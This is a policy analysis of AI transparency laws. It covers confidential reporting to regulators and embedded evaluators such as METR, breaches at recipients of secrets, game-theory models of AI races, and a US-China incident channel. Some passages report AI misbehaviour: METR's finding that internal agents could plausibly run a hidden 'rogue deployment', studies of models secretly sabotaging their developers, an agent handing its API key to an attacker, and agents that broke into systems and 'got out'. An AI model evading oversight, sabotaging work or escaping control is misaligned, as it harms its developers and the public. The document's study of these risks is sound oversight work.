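A company that doesn't want to help foreign readers can publish a summary and give the details to a regulator or an outside auditor. SB 53 and the EU code already divide information roughly this way. Charnock and colleagues think doing the same for internal models would deal with most of the risks of disclosure. This works only if the recipients keep the details secret and people who see only the summary have some reason to believe it.

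### Summaries, delays and relative figures

The simplest remedy is to keep public disclosures general. A company could announce that its internal models write code and generate training data, which would add little to what companies already say. It would tell only regulators and auditors which parts of its training process the models work on and how long they run without human direction.

Another remedy is to delay publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company tell regulators at once how an internal model is related to its other models, then publish the information a little later. This suits facts that soon lose their value to a competitor, such as the existence of a new training run. But the precedent they cite, OpenAI's description of its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller versions of its flagship, involves models that were on sale. If a company never releases a model, there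 is no launch date to determine when it should publish, so someone would have to set a deadline.

For computing power, Charnock and colleagues propose normalized figures, which show a quantity relative to a baseline. If a company sets its internal use in January at 100 and reports 150 in June, readers learn that use has grown by half but not how many chips the company has. However, learning about that growth might push competitors to speed up. Under the proposal, a relative figure that would still have this effect would go only to regulators, or to outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

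Even the four disclosures they consider most valuable needn't all be public. These include a company's safeguards and the share of training changes that human experts review. Another of the four covers the worrying behaviors a company monitors for, and they defend it partly by arguing that sending it privately to OES and its New York counterpart would be little burden. If companies later counted the defects that human reviewers found, those figures might also belong in private reports because they could expose gaps in oversight.

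Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. To save work, a company could black out the sensitive parts of the summary it already sends to OES and publish the rest. The public would then get regular news about internal models, which it doesn't get under SB 53. But foreign readers could also compare each version with the last to see which passages had disappeared.

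### What METR saw and what it published

METR has received more of this private information than most outsiders. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it also received nonpublic information about how the companies used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

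According to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public report of more than 300 pages on its findings across all of them. So the most alarming conclusion was public, while each company got a private account of its own position. Rivals learn less about any one company when results are pooled, but so do customers and legislators who want to know which company has the weakest controls.

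A reviewer can also judge what a company has redacted. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In its published review, METR (2026) discussed the redactions in the public version and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. That assurance helps readers who can't see the redacted passages, but a foreign laboratory gains almost nothing from it.

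Companies also withhold information without redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of another Anthropic report that contained no redactions but relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. A reader who looked only for blacked-out text would have thought the section was complete. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which tried to mark the conclusions that depended on nonpublic evidence.

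The hardest case came in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic hid exactly what was driving the speedup because the details were commercially valuable and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

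His second reason is the strongest form of the concern about rivals, and the redactions seem well suited to it because they covered the methods a lagging laboratory would want to copy. But they left in the overall pace, which is what a foreign government would most want to know when judging whether it was falling behind. None of the laws requires a company to publish such a figure. Anthropic disclosed it through a voluntary arrangement with an auditor, so confidential access sometimes leads to more public information than a disclosure law does.

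### Evaluators with desks at the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also called for independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

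Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that disputes over redactions arise because the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

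Anthropic settled on three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
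- At the third, they have similar publication rights and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Six METR employees work this way, with company hardware and office space.

Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. By default, though, evaluators in Anthropic's offices are told less about a model's architecture than the EU's AI Office, which gets a high-level description in every Model Report and can ask for a detailed one.

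Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement much as Charnock and colleagues do. The company wants to be publicly accountable but says some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The evaluators are supposed to see that information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

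OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November with the AI research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, details of monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), depending on the evaluation. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Apollo will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers.

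*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same chance, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. This is a better reason for delay than commercial advantage, and it sets a natural deadline, since most of the security case for secrecy ends once OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

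The evaluators at OpenAI seem to have much less freedom than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but praises the choice of evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

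These restrictions limit what a careless or disloyal evaluator could leak, but they also make it harder for an honest one to find problems, because an auditor who can read only the documents the company selected may not know what to ask.

### How well recipients keep secrets

METR's security record shows how a recipient can make mistakes even when it takes confidentiality seriously. It sorts information into six levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR (2026) says its staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, since a denial can reveal information. It discourages them from betting on public prediction markets about matters they may know from their work.

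In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR through a researcher's personal project. The researcher had put AI agents on a rented server behind a login page, but a bug in the AI-written software silently turned the login off. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, which let METR use a developer's models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its normal work involves heavy use and many error messages. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

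A second campaign in May came closer to that material. Attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models scanned METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models but also included some from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same system, but METR (2026) found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, although some was accessible in principle through the exposed database. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

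METR's most sensitive category of information includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A foreign intelligence service would want all of these, and its hackers would probably be more patient than thieves looking for free computing. METR deserves credit for publishing its near misses, since other recipients may have had similar ones without disclosing them.

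Government agencies have lost company secrets too. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies send filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC later accused a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders of using unpublished earnings announcements to make at least $4.1 million. The announcements were valuable because they were days or hours from becoming public. A regulator that held AI disclosures until a set publication date would also be storing information that is valuable to people who see it early.

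In January 2024 hackers broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which American chemical facilities had used to send the government their security plans and vulnerability assessments. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but warned the companies that the files might have been exposed. Like the security descriptions that EU signatories send to the AI Office, these files could show an attacker where to start.

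In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had accessed its executives' and employees' emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Even a well-protected filing portal can't prevent this kind of breach if officials discuss the filings by email.

SB 53's need-to-know rule for OES staff reduces how many people a foreign agency could bribe or deceive. It protects much less against a hacker who takes over an administrator's account. The three federal breaches don't show how likely OES is to suffer such an attack, because agencies that have kept their files safe rarely make the news.

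### The odds of at least one breach

Each extra recipient gives a thief another place to look. Suppose OES, New York's office, the EU AI Office and METR each have a 3 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, and the breaches are independent. The 3 percent is only an illustration. The chance that all four get through the year safely is 0.97 multiplied by itself four times, and the rest is the chance of at least one breach:

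1 − 0.97⁴ = 1 − 0.885 = 0.115, or about 11 percent

Over five years, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 46 percent. But the breaches might not be independent, since several recipients could use the same software and share its flaws. That would lower the chance of at least one breach in a year but raise the chance that several recipients lose their files at the same time.

The calculation counts all breaches equally, but some do more damage than others. Suppose the developer, like each of the four recipients, has a 3 percent chance of a breach each year. A theft from the developer does 100 points of damage, and a theft of its file from any one recipient does 5. The developer's expected loss from breaches of its own systems is 3 points a year, and the four recipients add 4 × 0.03 × 5, or 0.6 points. Sharing the information raises the chance of at least one breach from 3 percent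 to about 14 percent, but it raises the expected damage by only a fifth.

Five points is probably too many for one of California's summaries, which gives the company's conclusions about risks from internal use and needn't contain test scores. A thief at the developer could take the weights, the source code and the records of failed experiments. Five may be too few for an EU Model Report that describes a new architecture and the next six months of development. The calculation therefore gives more reason to worry about the EU's reports than about California's summaries, unless the AI Office's defenses are much better.

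It also leaves out two advantages for the thief. A single break-in at OES could expose the summaries of every large developer, while a thief targeting the companies would have to break into each one. A summary could also show which company had an internal model worth stealing.

Embedded evaluators pose a different risk because they can read sensitive files on the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its rules. An evaluator who works this way is one more person a spy could recruit, but needn't create another copy of the files for a hacker to find. A regulator could likewise send inspectors to read the most sensitive material on site instead of collecting it.

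### What outsiders can't check

Confidentiality has a drawback even if nobody steals the information. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can examine them. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published frameworks against them. But somebody first has to find evidence that contradicts those frameworks, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

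*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which shaped SB 53, based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". It called for public information, third-party evaluations and whistleblower protection, and found the AI industry systematically opaque in important areas. A confidential filing meets only part of that standard. Officials can read a company's claims, but an academic who suspects that a test was badly designed can't repeat it or point out the mistake.

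When only a few reviewers can see the evidence, their independence matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that part of the problem is who pays for the work. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators choose and place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

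Rules that protect secrets can discourage employees from speaking to the reviewers. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would weaken outside review whatever the reason for the dismissals.

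Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that has to publish every unflattering result may stop looking for such results. They also say that a promise of confidentiality can make a company more open with a reviewer. This is a good argument for keeping some findings private at first, but it is weaker once the company has had time to fix the problem.

METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions is a partial remedy. If METR says that a cut has hidden something important, readers know to trust the report less, while a rival learns only that a secret exists. OES, by contrast, has no duty to comment publicly on the summaries it receives, and its annual report will cover safety incidents, so Californians may never find out whether officials believed what a company told them about its internal models.

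## Whether a better-informed rival makes the race more dangerous

A rival that learns something about an American AI company might copy a method, take more risks because it is close behind, give up a race it can't win, or relax because the leader is weaker than it feared. Researchers have used game theory to work out when knowing about a competitor makes a technology race more dangerous, and the answer depends heavily on how close the race is.

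### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

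A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds first, the first team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which each team's safety level is the best one for it given what the others choose.

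Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. With two teams, and with safety never rising above 1, the rules are:

- **No information:** neither team knows any capability, even its own, and both choose a safety level of µ ÷ 2e.
- **Private information:** each team knows only its own capability and chooses c ÷ (1 + e), so stronger teams take more precautions.
- **Public information:** both teams know both capabilities, and the winner's safety level is the gap between them divided by e.

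When enmity is 1 and µ is 2, both teams take full precautions if they have no information, so the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005, but this gain would be cancelled out by the added 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The risk averages 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information.

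These averages combine close and uneven races, which differ greatly. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5. With private information, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 whoever it faces, so the risk is 25 percent. If both teams know each other's capability and the rival's is 1.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 70 percent. If the rival's is only 0.3, the leader can take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero.

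In this example, public knowledge makes the race safer whenever the weaker team has less than half the leader's capability, which is true of half of all possible pairs. It still raises the average risk, because once a leader is completely safe, a bigger lead can't reduce the risk any further.

When enmity is lower, public information can reduce even the average risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the formulas give a risk of 56 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

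In this model, learning how capable a competitor is doesn't make a team stronger, though learning the competitor's methods would. If a stolen technique raised the weaker team's capability from 0.3 to 1.2, and both teams knew about the increase, the risk in the example would rise from zero to 70 percent.

### Luck and the size of the lead

The team with the highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

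chance that the state ahead wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. Decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they know how to turn effort into results, such as when improving an existing technology.

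Some of the earlier findings still hold. Ignorance of all capabilities is at least as safe as private information, and enmity makes the race more dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, private information becomes safer once m passes 6.

Luck makes states more cautious because it reduces what they can gain by skipping precautions. As luck becomes more important, two states that know they are closely matched quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks in the hope of winning.

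The switch at 6 applies only to those values, and publicity doesn't always increase the risk beyond that point. When luck no longer matters, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply, and at the same values they give a risk of about 49 percent in both settings.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the gap with four historical cases, sorted by how much risk the trailing side took.

| What the two sides know | Small gap | Large gap |
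|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program | High risk: the US–Soviet missile race |
| Both capabilities | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing how many missiles it had.

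President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority before the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed him that the Soviets had made real progress, and because the United States was close behind, it hurried to put up its own satellite within four months.

These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The missile race was mainly about building more weapons, whereas the model is about skipping safety work on a new weapon. The Americans were also reacting to a false boast, which is worse than silence. An AI company that exaggerates its lead to impress investors could alarm a foreign government in the same way.

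A large, visible lead may also fail to make a very hostile rival cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a state that is behind waits to use the technology until it catches up, provided it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. An earlier draft of *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Stafford and colleagues that a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

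### Is the AI race close?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, the two countries are in the kind of race where the case for keeping capability levels private is strongest in both models.

Nobody has measured decisiveness in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as more decisive when they expect fast and certain progress. They warned in 2024 that hype about language models could make the race more dangerous, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Those forecasts are much less reassuring now that METR has reported a sharp speedup in Anthropic's AI development. But fast progress doesn't prove a laboratory could win by skipping safety tests.

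The models also assume that both sides have the same kind of information, but under SB 53 Beijing learns about American companies while Washington learns nothing about Chinese ones. In the earlier example, suppose the team with a capability of 1.2 learns that the leader's is 1.5, but the leader learns nothing and keeps its safety level at 0.75. The weaker team can win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.45, which raises the risk to about 55 percent. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.3, it can't win even with no safety precautions. The leader doesn't know this, so it takes no extra precautions and the risk stays at 25 percent.

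One-sided disclosure can therefore cause most of the harm that public information causes in a close race, without making an uneven race safer. The leader in the example needs to know how far behind its rival is before it can risk slowing down. By this reasoning, American intelligence about Chinese AI could do more for safety than Chinese knowledge of American AI.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it increased the risk to the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, the other player's behavior and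 fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. News that a rival is ahead might therefore encourage recklessness, while news that the rival is being careful might encourage caution. However, the players were not governments, and their unsafe choices did not endanger anyone else.

### Reassuring a rival without exposing oneself

Two rivals that both fear a dangerous race could agree to slow down, but each would need evidence that the other was keeping its promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make such deals because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is cheating. An inspection that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the rarity, in their view, because a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors look.

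A deal therefore has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. The first is that monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating. The second is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a state will cheat unless it faces at least a 60 percent chance of detection, and foreign spies alone can provide only a 30 percent chance. Inspections could raise that chance, but if the state can't safely let them raise it above 50 percent, no deal is possible. If it could safely allow 80 percent, any level from 60 to 80 percent would work. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

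The two requirements conflicted in Iraq. The country had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries suspicious and contributed to the war in 2003. The great powers had more success limiting large warships between the world wars, because each could check the others' fleets through espionage.

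Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be most intrusive for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian ones, such as cyber weapons. AI looks much more like these capabilities than like ones that are easy to monitor, because a frontier model is a set of files that a government could run on the same chips as a commercial chatbot.

They also argue that monitoring is less dangerous for a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, since outsiders already know a lot about it. This favors the United States, but the advantage is limited because an AI company may keep the evidence that its models are safe on the same systems as its most valuable research, so monitoring one could expose the other.

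A safety report can reassure a rival while also revealing what a model can do. Suppose the company that built Heron, the hypothetical model it never sells, reports that it has stopped letting Heron run experiments unsupervised until it has better monitoring. A reader in Beijing learns that the company will give up some speed for safety, but also that Heron can run useful experiments without supervision. The company can't easily leave out Heron's ability, because restricting a weak model wouldn't slow the company down and so wouldn't show restraint. Anthropic had the same problem when it withheld Mythos from the public, since Chinese officials reportedly came to fear the model as a weapon.

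An outside evaluator could confirm, without publishing any test scores, that a pause was real and set the company back. Beijing would then have to trust an evaluator that an American company had chosen.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider how a rival might react to visible restraint, but the numbers in their race model can be extended to cover this case. Suppose the leader, with a capability of 1.5, makes a binding public promise to take full precautions, which reduces its score to 0.5. A competitor with a capability of 1.2 could then win with a safety level of just under 0.7, for a risk of about 30 percent. That is far below the 70 percent risk of the open race, but the leader would lose, so it has little reason to make the promise alone. If enmity were below 0.3, however, the competitor would rather let the careful leader win than take the risk itself.

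### The case for letting a rival see more

Rivals who have to guess at a secret program may overestimate it. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. American scientists took risks partly because they feared a German program that was much less advanced than they thought. A Chinese government that overestimated American AI might likewise rush to deploy poorly tested models.

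Visible precautions could also weaken the argument for racing. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree because they think that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If that is right, evidence that American companies accept delays for safety could make Chinese restraint more likely.

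*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers publicly. Citizens who can't see the risks have less reason to demand that their government slow down.

Deterrence is a different reason to let rivals see a state's AI work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, and that expectation is supposed to stop it from trying.

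Such a threat works only if rivals can notice the project in time, find the computers it depends on and tell a bid for dominance from ordinary product development. The state behind the project also has to believe they can. The documents companies publish under SB 53 would be of little help, because the law doesn't require them to include such details.

Better information could also lead a rival to attack sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues' earlier draft cites a study by Bas and Coe of states that are trying to acquire new weapons. In that study, a rival's estimate of how soon the weapons would be ready predicted preventive war better than the existence of the program did. The EU code calls for a similar estimate from companies, of when they will have a model in a more dangerous risk tier. A foreign government that obtained a forecast of six months might attack before then. If it learned that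 the date was years away, it might call off an attack it had planned out of exaggerated fear.

A transparency law gives away information without requiring anything from foreign governments in return. A leader could instead offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states falls within certain limits.

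### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

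President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the idea at the White House later that week. ChinaTechNews quotes almost identical statements from the two governments in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

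The channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if an American company's AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack.

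SB 53 wouldn't help much in such a case, since its incident reports are confidential and usually not due for 15 days. Even the five days OpenAI took to admit its part in the Hugging Face break-in could be too long for a government that thinks it is under attack. A direct message could make clear that the attack was an accident without revealing how capable the agents were or how they got out.

The channel may still depend on domestic law. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who says both countries would first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. California allows its officials to share incident reports with the federal government, so SB 53 could supply some of the information Washington would need to warn Beijing. But under the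 law's narrow definition, OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

A company that lies about catastrophic risk in its public framework can face a fine in California, and customers, journalists and former employees may catch the lie. Chinese officials might therefore believe such a document more readily than a private assurance from the US government. But a diplomatic message can be quick and specific, and Washington can expect something in return.

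The channel wasn't operating by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times quotes the financier Stephen Wu as saying that the channel's value would depend on how the text defined an incident and who would answer at each end.

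In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could make Chinese models safer without revealing to China how capable the best American models are, although readers might learn something about hacking from a very detailed test of hacking skills.

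Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. No means of verifying it has been published either, so neither side has yet had to face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

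### When each side is right

Whether a disclosure makes the race more dangerous depends mainly on what the rival learns and how far behind it is.

| What the rival learns | Close race | Large American lead |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the leader's models are | Dangerous, especially if both sides think a small advantage will decide the race | May persuade the rival not to race, but a bitter enemy may take more risks or resort to sabotage |
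| How to build better models | Could put the rival ahead | Narrows the lead and can make an uneven race close |
| What precautions the leader takes | Reassuring if enmity is low; otherwise may show the rival how much safety it must give up to win | Little danger, and the rival may copy the precautions |

Critics of disclosure have their strongest case when they object to revealing methods. None of these arguments for openness requires a company to give away its training techniques, except as part of a bargain like Stafford and Trager's. The critics' concern applies most to the EU's confidential Model Reports.

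There is also a good case that disclosing capability levels makes the race more dangerous while China is close behind. A rival that learns it has almost caught up has a reason to cut corners on safety. SB 53 reveals nothing about Chinese laboratories, so American companies don't gain the information that might let them slow down safely.

Supporters of disclosure have the better case about disclosing precautions, which take up most of the published frameworks. Chinese laboratories can adopt an American company's safety tests without getting any closer to matching its best model. Supporters are also right about disclosing capability levels when a rival greatly overestimates the leader's capabilities and believes the correction.

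American officials may not know which kind of race they are in. Chinese laboratories, like American ones, can keep their best models for internal use, so the gap between released models may be a poor guide to the gap between the best models on each side.

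## Who may withhold information for national security

SB 53 and the EU code both let companies withhold information to protect national security. This exemption can keep useful details from foreign rivals, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing information. The risk of abuse depends on who decides what to withhold, what test they apply, how much they can remove and whether anyone checks.

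### California lets the company decide

California's SB 53 lets any frontier developer redact the documents it has to publish when this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The statute doesn't define "necessary", and the developer needs no approval from the state's Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general or a federal agency. A developer knows its own technology better than any official does, but it usually doesn't know what Chinese intelligence already has, so it may misjudge whether a passage would reveal anything new to a rival.

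The company must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it might write that it cut two paragraphs on monitoring because they would help an attacker avoid detection. If that explanation would reveal too much, it could write only that it removed material for security reasons. The company must also keep the original text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give anyone a right to see it, and it doesn't set up a procedure for challenging a redaction.

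The law still provides some checks on redaction. The attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably isn't compliant. The five-year rule would preserve evidence for such a case. An employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents could also report an unlawful redaction to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. But the attorney general is unlikely to sue unless someone first suspects that a redaction is unjustified.

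The redaction clause applies only when a developer "publishes" a document, so it doesn't cover the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers file with OES in confidence. It doesn't cover incident reports either, so OES officials should receive both unredacted. This may make little difference in practice, because the company writes the summary and can leave out a topic without saying so, whereas public readers of a redacted framework at least know that something is missing.

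### Exceptions for federal work

SB 53's exceptions for work with the US government are broader than its redaction clause, and readers can't see when a developer has used them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military used a frontier model in lawful cyber operations, the developer wouldn't have to cover the risks of those operations in its framework or in its summaries to OES. The developer would still have to consider whether criminals could misuse the same model. It would also have to report a loss of control that injured someone, since that requirement doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

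SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose the Defense Department buys access to an unreleased model and the contract forbids the company to reveal that the model exists. Giving the department access would count as deployment, so the company would normally have to publish a transparency report. The contract would appear to override that duty, and it could also keep the company from telling OES about the model.

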